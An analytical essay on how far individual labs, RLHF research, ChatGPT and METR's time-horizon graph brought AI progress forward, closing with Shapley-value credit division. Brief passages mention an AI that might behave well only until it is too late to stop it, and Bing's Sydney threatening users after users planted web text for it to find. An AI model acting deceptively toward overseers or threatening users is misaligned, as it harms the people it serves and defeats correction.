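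These numbers help predict how soon an ability will become widely available, but they are less useful for judging how much one frontier lab changed the timeline, because open and Chinese labs are rarely its closest competitors. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that several labs followed within months, and repeats a rumour that Anthropic managed it about two weeks after the announcement. If the rumour is true, the relevant lag for judging how much OpenAI sped AI up is closer to two weeks than to four months.

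The problem with the steamboat example arises here too. *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis, measures the time between the first closed model and the first open model to reach the same test score. By that method, DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, was about 4.3 months behind o1-preview. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work", and contrast it with open models from the summer of 2026 that can do many real programming jobs. Someone who cares about economic effects might therefore say that R1 didn't replicate o1.

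Epoch AI gives two reasons its estimate may be too short. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, probably because their makers tune them harder for the public ones. Leading labs also sometimes don't release their best models, so the most advanced model may be missing from the comparison.

### Followers who had help

When others catch up with a leader quickly, the leader may have been replaceable, or may equally have been very easy to follow, though people often treat the short lag as proof of the first.

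The simplest kind of help is showing that something can be done. Epoch AI calls this the "four minute mile" effect. Roger Bannister ran the first mile in under four minutes in May 1954, and John Landy beat his time 46 days later. Bannister may have helped Landy by showing him that it was possible, but Landy had been within three seconds of the mark since 1952 and might well have broken it that summer anyway.

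In a similar AI case, a small academic team came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months, before DeepMind had published the details. On one measure of accuracy, the team's program scored about 80 and DeepMind's about 90. But the team knew the outline of DeepMind's design and knew that it worked, so the seven months alone don't show how long they would have taken without knowing either.

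Published details also help, though Cottier's figures suggest they save less time than the basic insight. EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that tried to replicate GPT-3, copied OpenAI's published training settings instead of searching for its own. Cottier estimated that this saved about a month. Publishing all such settings would save a replicator around 8 per cent of its computing costs.

A follower depends more directly on the leader when it uses distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs so that it picks up some of the stronger model's abilities. In September 2026 a joint advisory from three US security agencies, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of doing this on an industrial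 scale. It describes distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy and alleges that DeepSeek used it to train R1, the same model that was 4.3 months behind o1-preview. If the allegation is right, DeepSeek was learning partly from its rivals' products when it reached that 4.3-month lag.

China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The two governments disagree about whether the practice is legitimate, but h does not depend on that. It is greater than zero if a company would have taken longer without a stronger model to learn from.

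It is uncertain how much longer development would have taken without distillation. The agencies say only that distillation makes it "significantly shorter". Epoch AI thinks the patchy evidence suggests that a lab with a tenth of the leaders' computing power could use distillation to close much of the gap, but probably not all of it. A crackdown on distillation might offer a rough test, since Chinese models should fall further behind if distillation was important. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in November that they might fall up to nine months behind. But American export controls on chips were also restricting the same companies at the time, so a longer lag would not isolate the effect of distillation.

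The result also depends on whether we imagine removing one leading lab or all the American ones. Without OpenAI, a Chinese company could still have distilled models from Anthropic or Google and kept most of the benefit. Without any American frontier lab, it would have had nobody to copy. The second comparison gives a much larger h, but it measures the effect of a whole industry. People who cite distillation to show that one lab's work was irreplaceable are sometimes using this industry-wide figure.

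### Rivals who kept quiet

Secrecy can make the lag look too long instead of too short. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* lists Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace, who presented natural selection to the public together in 1858, among the famous cases of simultaneous discovery. But Darwin had worked out the main idea by about 1838 and kept it largely to himself. A historian who had only the publications would see a tie, and one who had only Wallace's paper and *On the Origin of Species* (1859) would put Darwin a year behind.

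Google announced LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, in May 2021 but didn't open it to the general public. OpenAI released ChatGPT 18 months later, in November 2022. Google released Bard, which ran on a version of LaMDA, less than four months after that, in March 2023. If the milestone is the existence of a fluent general-purpose chatbot, OpenAI may not have brought it forward at all. This assumes that LaMDA in 2021 was comparable with ChatGPT, which outsiders couldn't check because Google hadn't released it.

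The answer changes if the milestone is a chatbot that anybody can use. Google had the technology but chose not to release it, and might have waited another year or more if OpenAI had not released a chatbot first. In that case h is large, and OpenAI's acceleration was well over four months. A lab can be hard to replace as the company willing to release a technology even if others would have invented it just as soon.

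### Do rivals fill every gap?

A lab with enough rivals is replaceable, even if each rival is slow. Suppose each of n labs has the same small chance of finding an idea in any month, and one lab working alone would need 24 months on average. If the labs search independently, the average wait until the first one finds it is 24/n months, which is six months with four labs and 2.4 months with ten.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption that labs act independently. If all the labs ignore an idea for the same reason, such as a shared belief that it wastes computing power, ten labs may take as long as one to try it. In Cottier's account of GPT-3, for example, Google and DeepMind had everything they needed except the belief that it was worth doing.

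Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) uses this to attack the whole "others would do it" argument. Conjecture is a London AI safety company whose chief executive, Connor Leahy, had some experience of trying to catch up with OpenAI as a co-founder of EleutherAI. The company was replying to Christiano, who had defended RLHF research partly by arguing that it was "increasingly overdetermined that people would have done it". Conjecture answered that markets become efficient only when many well-informed people compete hard, and that before ChatGPT there were few researchers at the cutting edge of AI and little commercial pressure on them.

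Conjecture's example is chain-of-thought prompting, which means getting a model to write out its reasoning step by step before it answers. According to Conjecture, a small circle of people around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on OpenAI's models, knew the trick for a few years before it became widely known. Labs then began training models to reason this way, and the models improved considerably. If that is right, companies missed a simple and valuable idea for years, even though they had every reason to want it. But hobbyists found the trick first, which is awkward for Conjecture because it suggests that the trick was easy to discover. The delay was in getting the right people to notice it, so whoever publicised the trick may have been harder to replace than whoever found it.

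Conjecture is less convincing when it argues that a small step forward now has large consequences later because progress is exponential. Suppose that ability grows as C(t) = C₀e^(gt), and somebody's work puts the field ahead by a time δ. The new curve is C₀e^(g(t+δ)). The difference in ability between the two curves grows, but the new curve still reaches each level of ability only δ sooner. Ord calls this an advancement. A two-week lead gained in 2023 therefore makes AGI arrive only two weeks sooner, unless the early step also raises the growth rate, for example by drawing in money that would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

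Conjecture has a better reply to the researcher who thinks two weeks is too little to worry about. If every alignment researcher reasons that way, the small accelerations add up. Twenty accelerations of two weeks each would come to about nine months, provided they did not overlap and rivals would not have made up the time anyway.

Eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all modern language models, in a 2017 paper about machine translation. They wanted translation models that were better and faster to train, and fear of superhuman AI played no part. Google would very probably have produced the transformer at about the same time even if the AI safety movement had never existed. This seriously weakens the claim that the movement is responsible for modern AI as a whole, because the transformer is the most important of its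 supposed contributions.

The transformer doesn't show that every later step was equally replaceable. Google had it for three years before OpenAI published GPT-3, and had far more computers than OpenAI throughout. Cottier put the cost of GPT-3's final training run at about $12 million, which Google could easily have afforded. Google did build large transformers of its own, but OpenAI, a much smaller company, ran the decisive experiment in scale. So people with no connection to the safety movement invented the transformer, but a lab that the movement had helped to inspire saw sooner than others what could be done with it. On Cottier's estimates, OpenAI's contribution sped up progress by something like six months to a year.

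We also can't say how replaceable the transformer's inventors were. Once they published it, other groups adopted it and had no reason to invent it again. It therefore looks like the work of a single team, but Merton would have predicted that even if a rival had been a month away from inventing it.

By Conjecture's own account of markets, labs should be easier to replace in 2026 than OpenAI was in 2020. American companies are now building data centres in an effort that Epoch AI considers larger than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme at their peaks, and many well-funded teams are looking for the next improvement. Someone would probably soon be willing to spend $12 million on an idea like GPT-3. It could still take much longer for anyone to fund an idea that needs billions of dollars, or one that all the leading labs dismiss for the same reason.

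## How much did safety research itself speed AI up?

Fear of superhuman AI motivated one of the methods OpenAI used to turn a transformer into ChatGPT, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), though not the invention of the transformer itself. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017, wanted to learn how to make AI systems do what people want. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, he defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disputed the defence in the comments. They are among the few people who have estimated in numbers how far a piece of safety research moved the date of AGI, and they gave enough of their reasoning for others to check it.

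### From a safety project to ChatGPT

A language model fresh from its initial training only continues text. Someone who types in a question may get back three more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. To make the model answer, developers usually begin by collecting good answers written by people and training the model to imitate them, which they call supervised fine-tuning. In RLHF they then have the model produce several answers to the same request and ask people which they prefer. From these judgements they train a second network, the reward model, which gives every answer a score r. In the usual version, the scores translate into a prediction about human taste:

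P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73 per cent. Finally, the developers adjust the language model by trial and error until its answers score higher. The reward model replaces the human judges in this last stage because they could never read all the answers required.

Christiano first wrote about the approach in 2015. He expected it to run into trouble eventually, because people can't always judge the consequences of what an AI does, and because an AI might behave well only until it was too late to stop it. But most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had no interest in its deeper flaws. He wanted to get the basic method working so that people would start working on those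 flaws.

When Paul Christiano started full-time at OpenAI in 2017, he considered using feedback generated by an algorithm, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more convincing. The experiment worked surprisingly well. That summer Christiano and a colleague, Alec Radford, tried the method on an older type of language model, but the results weren't good enough to pursue. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, who had joined OpenAI at about the same time as Christiano, built a larger team to apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to language models. The team finished its first project in 2019. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over, and the team refined the method until it seemed ready for commercial use. Some of its members then began putting it into products. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021, nearly two years before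 ChatGPT was released.

### Ten billion dollars in weeks

Christiano's post argued that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", since simpler methods worked nearly as well, and that the more important it became, the more certain it was that somebody else would have developed it. Habryka was baffled to read this so soon after ChatGPT's release. He thought ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities research as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, by raising OpenAI's value and setting off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He gave RLHF most of the credit.

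Christiano called the $10 billion "totally unreasonable" and asked how much was invested altogether. Habryka guessed $200–500 billion in 2023, with about $100 billion going to new companies and the rest spent inside firms such as Google and Microsoft. He also guessed that investment varies by about 50 per cent from year to year, and that about half of this variation depends on which products take off. The variation due to products would then be $50–125 billion, and $10 billion is 8 to 20 per cent of that. He thought this share was about right for the biggest AI product in years.

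They had mostly been using different definitions of AI investment. Ten billion dollars is 2 per cent of $500 billion and 5 per cent of $200 billion, and Christiano said he would probably agree to a rise of that size. He guessed that 2–5 per cent more total investment would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the rise lasted only one year. He estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks, allowing for the release's other possible effects.

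Christiano didn't show how he converted percentages to weeks, but a simple calculation comes close to his figure of less than a week for a one-year rise in spending. If a year's progress were exactly proportional to that year's spending, a rise of 2–5 per cent would add 1.0 to 2.6 weeks of progress. His lower figure therefore implies that progress increases less than proportionally with spending, which is plausible because training experienced researchers takes longer than buying chips.

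He also said that the answer depends on how fast investment was growing anyway. Suppose the extra money buys one more week of progress at the 2023 pace. If the field will be moving twice as fast as it nears AGI, regardless of what anyone did in 2023, AGI arrives only half a week earlier. If the early progress attracts more money and the whole later boom therefore starts a week sooner, AGI arrives a full week earlier.

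Habryka's estimate was 8–16 weeks, which he accepted wasn't enormously far from Christiano's. He thought that much of the new money would go directly towards AGI rather than into ordinary applications, and so would do three to five times as much to bring AGI forward. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies, and expected the initial investment to attract more.

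| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Investment added by ChatGPT | about $10 billion | about $10 billion |
| Share of all AI investment in 2023 | 2–5% | 2–5% |
| Effect per dollar, against average AI investment | no adjustment | 3–5 times |
| Small chance of a very large effect | no separate allowance | included |
| AGI arrives sooner by | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |

The gap between Christiano's and Habryka's estimates comes almost entirely from the effect they attribute to the money, rather than the amount. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives 3–10 weeks. At the midpoints, this raises his estimate from a week and a half to six weeks, while Habryka's midpoint is twelve. The other six weeks must come from follow-on investment and the chance of a very large effect. A one-in-ten chance that ChatGPT brought AGI forward by an extra 60 weeks would account for all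 six. A one-in-a-hundred chance would add only about four days, and nobody has data that would distinguish between the two probabilities.

The multiplier is easier to examine. Habryka had long guessed, with huge uncertainty, that a dollar spent on AGI research speeds things up ten times as much as a dollar spent on applications. If that is right, and a tenth of all AI investment in 2023 aimed at AGI, then about half of ChatGPT's $10 billion would have had to aim at AGI for it to count three times as much as average money, and nearly all of it for it to count five times as much. Three therefore seems possible for money that went to OpenAI and its closest rivals, but five seems too high because the boom also paid for many writing assistants and customer-service bots.

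Both men were guessing at the 2023 total around the start of that year. Stanford University's annual AI Index later put worldwide corporate investment in AI for 2023 at about $189 billion. Some $96 billion of that was private investment, close to Habryka's guess for new companies. But these totals cover deals such as share purchases and acquisitions, and leave out most of what Google and Microsoft spent on their own research and data centres. Habryka's guess for that kind of spending was $100 billion to $400 billion, which another commenter thought was too high. The commenter argued that if four big companies each spent $50 billion, with two dollars going to equipment for every dollar of salary, each would be paying about 55,000 people to work on AI, out of a total staff of roughly 100,000 to 200,000. The commenter's own guess was about $50 billion for the major companies together. A smaller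 total makes ChatGPT's effect proportionally larger. The same $10 billion would be nearly 7 per cent of a $150 billion total.

The choice of total also matters in the Stanford figures. Corporate investment in AI as a whole fell by about a fifth in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, but private investment in generative AI, which produces text and images, rose almost ninefold to about $25 billion. This shift fits Habryka's view that ChatGPT drew funds towards the companies closest to AGI. The increase in generative AI investment is also large enough to include his figure of $10 billion, though GPT-4 and the popular image generators of 2022 could also explain part of it.

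Christiano preferred to ask how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long. He thought ChatGPT had an impact because language models were already much better than the public realised, and that people would have noticed eventually anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If it would have set off the same rush of investment, ChatGPT started that rush 15 weeks early, which could have brought AGI forward by at most about 15 weeks, even if nothing but the rush mattered. Chip design and ordinary research would have continued during those weeks anyway, so the real figure should be well below 15. The upper half of Habryka's range is therefore plausible only if GPT-4 alone would have caused a smaller or much later rush. That could be true if OpenAI had offered GPT-4 only to software developers, as it first did with GPT-3.

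In February, UBS analysts estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users faster than any previous consumer application. Habryka then raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half. Applying that increase to his range gives 12–24 weeks. Rapid user growth is some evidence of investment, but it also fits Christiano's explanation that the public was catching up with progress that had already happened.

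### What RLHF contributed

Estimating how much RLHF sped AI up also requires estimating how much of ChatGPT's impact came from RLHF. Habryka credited it with at least half, which on his original figures would be a speedup of at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thought OpenAI would have had about the same success if it had instead trained the model to imitate good conversations. He argued that it mattered more that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk to ordinary users and made it very easy to try. Another commenter thought most of the excitement came from the free and convenient chat window, and that a chatbot made with cruder methods would have impressed a journalist or investor just as much.

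Comparing two earlier OpenAI models comes close to testing this. OpenAI made text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on the answers that human reviewers had rated highest, and text-davinci-003 by full RLHF, which trains against a reward model. It released text-davinci-003 to developers only days before ChatGPT. Christiano had seen side-by-side comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. One user who had run small Turing tests on 002 found it unimpressive, but thought ChatGPT was clearly better at dialogue on the day it came out. Another found ChatGPT roughly as good as 003 and more annoying to use.

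This comparison is weak evidence for either side. OpenAI may have improved 003 in other ways, such as by using different data, so RLHF may not explain all of the difference between the models. But 002 had already learned from human ratings, which OpenAI might not have collected if nobody there had worked on RLHF. In that case, the alternative to ChatGPT might have been worse than 002.

The independent researcher Gwern Branwen raised a more basic problem, that average scores on tame test questions are poor evidence of how a chatbot will behave when thousands of people try to make it misbehave. A company deciding whether to release a product may care more about its worst answers than its typical ones. Habryka similarly said that earlier chatbots had suffered most from saying controversial things. Christiano replied that their main problem was far weaker underlying models.

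Microsoft then accidentally ran something like the missing experiment. In February 2023 it added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, insulted and threatened some users. Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka concluded that a company could sell a product trained with RLHF but not one trained only with supervised training. He offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to repair Sydney with more supervised training alone, its failures would remain substantially worse than ChatGPT's.

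But Sydney was badly trained, so it is poor evidence of what good supervised training could have achieved. It repeated itself a great deal, as one commenter noted, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, though both had been trained without full RLHF. Sydney also ran on a different model, an early version of GPT-4, and could search the web, where users planted text for it to find. Sydney does show that a leading company could put a very capable model into a chat window, without RLHF if Branwen was right, and be embarrassed by the result. That makes the interface explanation look incomplete. RLHF probably mattered less for how clever ChatGPT seemed than for whether OpenAI could leave it open to the public. That would give RLHF a substantial share of the credit, though the share can hardly be measured.

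### Would somebody else have developed RLHF?

Habryka's main evidence that RLHF was hard to replace was that nobody outside the safety movement had pursued it. He wrote that in the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, no other capabilities-focused lab had set up its own RLHF system except Anthropic, whose staff came largely from OpenAI. The gap was in fact two and a half years, which makes his point stronger. DeepMind did describe Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, in September 2022, but Irving was working there by then and co-wrote the paper, so neither Sparrow nor Anthropic's system counts as independent of the safety movement.

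Christiano answered that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman, a specialist in reinforcement learning who liked to make useful things, would obviously have done this or something equally good. Habryka thought Schulman a bad example, because concern about safety motivated him too, and he might have stayed away from RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercialisation. Habryka wanted examples of RLHF teams at organisations with no connection to Christiano. The record before ChatGPT supports Habryka by that standard, but it shows only that no rival had started yet, and Christiano's claim was that rivals would start once there was money in it. Conjecture observed that few researchers worked at the cutting edge before ChatGPT, which explains why rivals might have been slow to start, but not how slow.

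Defenders of RLHF can't claim both that their work was valuable because it probably wouldn't have happened otherwise and that its commercial effects would have happened anyway. Habryka said people had made the first claim to him in earlier arguments. Christiano avoided this inconsistency by saying he had always expected someone to do the work, and that doing it earlier let researchers start sooner on the harder problems. But if his team gave safety researchers RLHF two years early, it gave OpenAI's product developers RLHF two years early as well. The benefit to safety may still have been larger than the commercial effect. Christiano conceded that it was smaller than he had hoped, because most of the follow-up research had needed far bigger models than he expected, so researchers could have waited.

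In a footnote he added long after the post, Christiano "wildly" guessed at his total effect. He thought his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 put him among the top 100 people accelerating AI progress but not among the top 10. He guessed that it sped progress up by a few tenths of a per cent during those years and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. These two estimates are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of four years is 4.4 days.

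The agreement shows that Christiano did the sum correctly, but his answer depends on the few tenths of a per cent, for which he gave no derivation. He was also estimating one person's contribution, while Habryka was estimating the effect of a whole line of research through one product. If Christiano was responsible for a tenth of RLHF's development, and RLHF for half of ChatGPT's impact, Habryka's 8–16 weeks would make Christiano's share about three to six days. The two men could therefore disagree widely about RLHF and still agree about Christiano. Christiano also suspected that if such large effects were claimed for every notable event in the field, they would add up to far more than the actual total. This problem of dividing credit arises well beyond this case.

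Christiano thought critics had focused on the wrong issue, and that the strongest case against safety researchers was that they had helped train language models at all. Habryka's guess that going from GPT-2 to GPT-3 increased investment more than going from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT is consistent with this. But GPT-3 wasn't a safety project, so its effect counts against the safety researchers who worked on it rather than safety research itself.

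*I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* recounts that MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, decided in 2018 to keep most of its results private unless it had a particular reason to publish them, partly for fear of advancing capabilities. The same policy would have done little to stop RLHF from speeding AI up, because OpenAI developed both the method and ChatGPT and could have used its own research without publishing it.

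### Does measuring AI speed it up?

In 2021, before ChatGPT, Christiano had given a general reason not to worry much about such side effects. He said in an online question-and-answer session, *AMA: Paul Christiano, alignment researcher*, that even if he tried full-time to push AI forward, he would be a small part of that effort, whereas he was a much larger part of the work on making it safe. Beth Barnes, an alignment researcher, replied that if safety researchers were broadly right about AI, they must be right about some important things that the rest of the field had wrong, so they might contribute as much as a much larger group of ordinary researchers. She added that Christiano sometimes overestimated how obvious things were to everyone else.

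Barnes's argument has held up well. OpenAI's early bet on scale is the kind of insight she had in mind, since Google had the means to make the same bet but not the conviction. Barnes went on to run METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do in order to judge how dangerous they are. A participant in a later online discussion argued that she was now making a mistake very similar to Christiano's by underestimating how much METR speeds up AI.

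METR's best-known product is a graph of AI models' "time horizons". *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's time horizon as the time people usually need for tasks that the model can complete half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. David Rein, one of the researchers, explained in an interview (Filan, 2026, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*) that the tasks are mostly in software engineering, cyber security and machine learning because METR is most worried about AI that could take over AI research and make progress very rapid. People who want such AI can use the same graph to track progress toward it.

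*Measuring is not enough anymore* (2026), whose author had built one of the tasks in METR's collection, argues against the graph. Its main evidence is a January 2026 article in which two partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia cited METR and called the performance of such AI agents the "one exponential curve to bet on". Since venture capitalists tend to follow one another, the author thinks the graph has probably brought more money into AI. The essay also compares the graph with Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at regular intervals. Gordon Moore, the chip-company founder it is named after, said in 2000 that the law had become "kind of a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company invested enough to keep up with the curve.

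The Sequoia article shows that investors use the graph to explain a bet, but not that they would have bet less without it. By January 2026 they had many other reasons to be excited about AI agents. *How to game the METR plot*, an essay critical of how people read the graph, also raises the suspicion that the graph has influenced significant investment decisions, but its author acknowledges not having been in any boardrooms.

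A commenter on *Measuring is not enough anymore* objected that METR published the graph in March 2025, so it can't have influenced models released before then. This is true, so the graph didn't create the trend. The commenter also argued that scaling laws are closer to laws of physics than to Moore's law. This argument is weaker, because people still decide how much computing power to buy.

If the graph had sped progress up a great deal, the curve should have steepened after March 2025, but it had already steepened before then. Rein thought, with low confidence, that the doubling time had been about four months since 2024. In a January 2026 note on the graph's limitations, METR (2026) said that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper, which means they doubled about every three and a half months. At the four-month rate, the same growth would have taken a little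 over ten months, so progress was about five or six weeks ahead of the earlier trend. That difference is too small to support a conclusion, given METR's warning that people overstate the precision of the measurements. Even if it is real, most of it surely came from more computing power and better training methods.

A METR researcher, speaking personally, had replied to a similar worry about the graph. The researcher accepted that drawing attention to a measure during a boom creates some hype, but argued that telling everyone would inform the public more than it encouraged AI companies, because the companies already believed AI could soon do AI research and were explicitly aiming for it, while the public didn't know this. If the graph were mainly driving investment, companies would be asking METR how to improve their models on long tasks, customers would be choosing products by time horizon,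 and leaked plans would set targets such as 16 hours by a certain quarter. Moore's law helped chip makers plan the next generation of chips, but a time horizon is much harder to plan around. METR had also avoided publishing a leaderboard or colouring the graph by company. An employee of a frontier lab added that the lab cared about AI's ability to do research, but that METR's benchmark had nothing to do with it.

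Both of them had reasons to understate the effect, but the researcher's list is useful because outsiders could look for the items on it. The critics' best evidence is a venture firm's article, which is not on the list. By Christiano's conversion of money into time, each extra 1 per cent of total AI investment brings AGI forward by about three days. To bring AGI forward by even as much as his low estimate for ChatGPT, the graph would have had to raise total AI investment by around 2 per cent.

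## How can one effect be divided among many contributors?

The estimates for RLHF, ChatGPT and METR's graph can't be added together, because part of ChatGPT's effect is also RLHF's effect. Adding up the effects of everyone who contributed to either would count the same weeks many times. The founders of a single lab raise the same problem. At the 2026 trial, a lawyer pressed Elon Musk on why he had never given OpenAI the billion dollars mentioned at its launch. Musk replied that he had also contributed his reputation and ideas, and that "Without me, it would not exist", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever could each plausibly say the same. If all four are right, each can claim all of OpenAI's effect on the date of AGI.

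### Two founders

Suppose Anna and Ben found a company that brings an AI milestone forward by 12 months, and neither could have founded it alone. Without Anna, there would be no company and the milestone would come 12 months later, so her counterfactual effect is 12 months. The same is true of Ben. Their effects add up to 24 months, even though the company brought the milestone forward by only 12.

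Both figures are correct. One compares the real world with a world without Anna, and the other with a world without Ben. But they shouldn't be added, because once one founder has left, the other's departure changes nothing more. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* used the example of two co-founders to make this point to Christiano, who had objected that Habryka's attributions added up to too much.

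Now suppose that either founder could have built the same company alone, just as quickly. If Anna stays out, Ben goes ahead and the date doesn't move, so her counterfactual effect is zero. By the same reasoning, so is his. Yet if both had stayed out, the milestone would have come 12 months later. This is overdetermination, in which several causes were each enough to produce the outcome. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at roughly the same time. Another of its examples is ten people who each copy GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, and make it freely available. The first copy released does all the damage, but none of the ten makes a difference, because the other nine would have done it anyway.

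The same difficulty can arise when we judge frontier labs by imagining them removed one at a time. If the labs are replaceable enough, each will seem to have had almost no effect, even if together they brought AGI forward by decades.

### Sharing credit

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint result in 1953, in *A value for n-person games*. Let v(S) be the number of months by which the milestone comes forward if only the people in group S take part, compared with a world where nobody does. Imagine the contributors joining one at a time in a random order, with every order equally likely. Each person adds something to the group that is already there when they join. Their Shapley value is the average of what they add over all the orders:

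φ(i) = average of [v(P with i) − v(P)]

where P is the group that joined before person i. With two founders there are only two orders to check.

| Order of joining | Both necessary: Anna adds | Both necessary: Ben adds | Either sufficient: Anna adds | Either sufficient: Ben adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, then Ben | 0 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Ben, then Anna | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Shapley value (months) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

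The shares now add up to 12 months in both cases. Shapley proved that only this method meets three conditions. First, the shares must add up to the total, and anyone who makes no difference to any group must get nothing. Second, interchangeable contributors must get equal shares. Third, if the same people produce two separate results, each person's share of the combined result must equal the sum of their shares in the two.

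The average includes orders that never happened because using only the real order would make credit depend on timing. Whoever joined last would get all the credit when everyone was necessary, and whoever joined first would get it when anyone was sufficient. Sempere worries that people would then time their contributions to collect more credit, for instance by waiting for another donor to commit before giving the last dollar a project needs.

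A replaceable contributor gets a smaller share, though usually not zero. In Shapley (1967), *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, one trader has a right glove, two others have a left glove each, and only a complete pair is worth anything. The owner of the right glove gets two thirds of the value and the other two get a sixth each. If the owner of the right glove is instead an indispensable funder, and the other two are researchers, either of whom could run the lab, the funder gets eight of the 12 months and each researcher gets two. The counterfactual effect would be 12 months for the funder and zero for each researcher.

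The method's results depend on whom we count as contributors. Sempere supposes that an Indian state vaccinates three million people and that a charity's reminders bring in another 500,000. The charity's share is 250,000 if the government counts as one contributor, but about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies that are all needed. If Ben's half of the work turns out to have required nine people, Anna's share falls from six months to 1.2, though she did the same thing. If we also include the inventors of the transformer and the makers of the chips, everybody's share shrinks further.

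The Shapley value also requires more imaginary worlds. Anna's counterfactual effect compares the real world with one alternative. Her Shapley value requires a date for every possible group of contributors, which means four worlds for two founders and 1,024 for ten people, all but one of them imaginary.

Musk's lawsuit included an attempt to put a number on one founder's share. His damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, credited him with 50 to 75 per cent of the value of OpenAI's non-profit, or $65.5 billion to $109.4 billion, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge to weigh $135 billion damages theory in Musk lawsuit against OpenAI*. OpenAI objected that Wazzan had not evaluated anybody else's contribution, including that of the scientists who developed ChatGPT. "I don't need to know all the other people," he had testified, as quoted in Briefly's *Elon Musk accused of making up math to squeeze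 $134B from OpenAI*. For a Shapley value, he would have needed to. With two founders, the general formula for Anna's share is

φ(Anna) = ½ × [v(Anna alone) + v(both) − v(Ben alone)]

so her share depends directly on what Ben could have done without her. The jury never had to decide what Musk's share was.

The Shapley value suits problems like dividing damages or a prize, because there is a fixed amount to share out. Dubey, Neyman and Weber, in *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, describe the requirement that shares add up to the total as natural for fair division, and study the theory without it. Months of acceleration need to be divided only if someone wants to compare how much credit people deserve.

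### Making a decision

Sempere also recommends using the Shapley value to choose what to do. In his main example, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Together they can fund a large project that produces 15 units of good, or each can fund a small project alone that produces 10. If each expects the other to support the large project, each reasons that giving to it adds 15 units while a small project adds 10, so both give to it and the world gets 15. If they compare Shapley values, each gets credit for only 7.5 units from the large project, so both choose the small ones and the world gets 20.

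But the same rule gives bad advice when the other person's choice is already settled. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026), a blog post defending counterfactual effects, takes an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Four people can together rescue a hundred others, but if any of the four stays away, all hundred die. One of the four could instead save fifty other people alone. An equal share of the joint rescue is only 25 lives, so someone who maximised their share would leave, and fifty more people would die.

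A defender of the Shapley value can answer that if the other three will certainly go, their choices are fixed and only one person is still deciding. That gives the right answer, but with a single decision-maker the Shapley value equals the counterfactual effect, as Sempere notes. The remaining disagreement is about cases where other people's choices are still open. For example, big donors who deal with each other year after year adjust to one another's habits, so none of them can safely treat the others' choices as fixed. Even then, each donor could use counterfactual effects if they could accurately forecast how the others would react, and people who can talk to each other can agree on the better plan.

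For Anna, deciding whether to start the company, the useful figure is the expected change in the date if she stays out. If p is the chance that Ben would succeed without her, her expected effect is 12 × (1 − p) months, or three months if she thinks p is 0.75. She has to find out how likely Ben is to succeed without her, but the Shapley figure is six months whatever that chance is, so it would be right only if she put p at 0.5.

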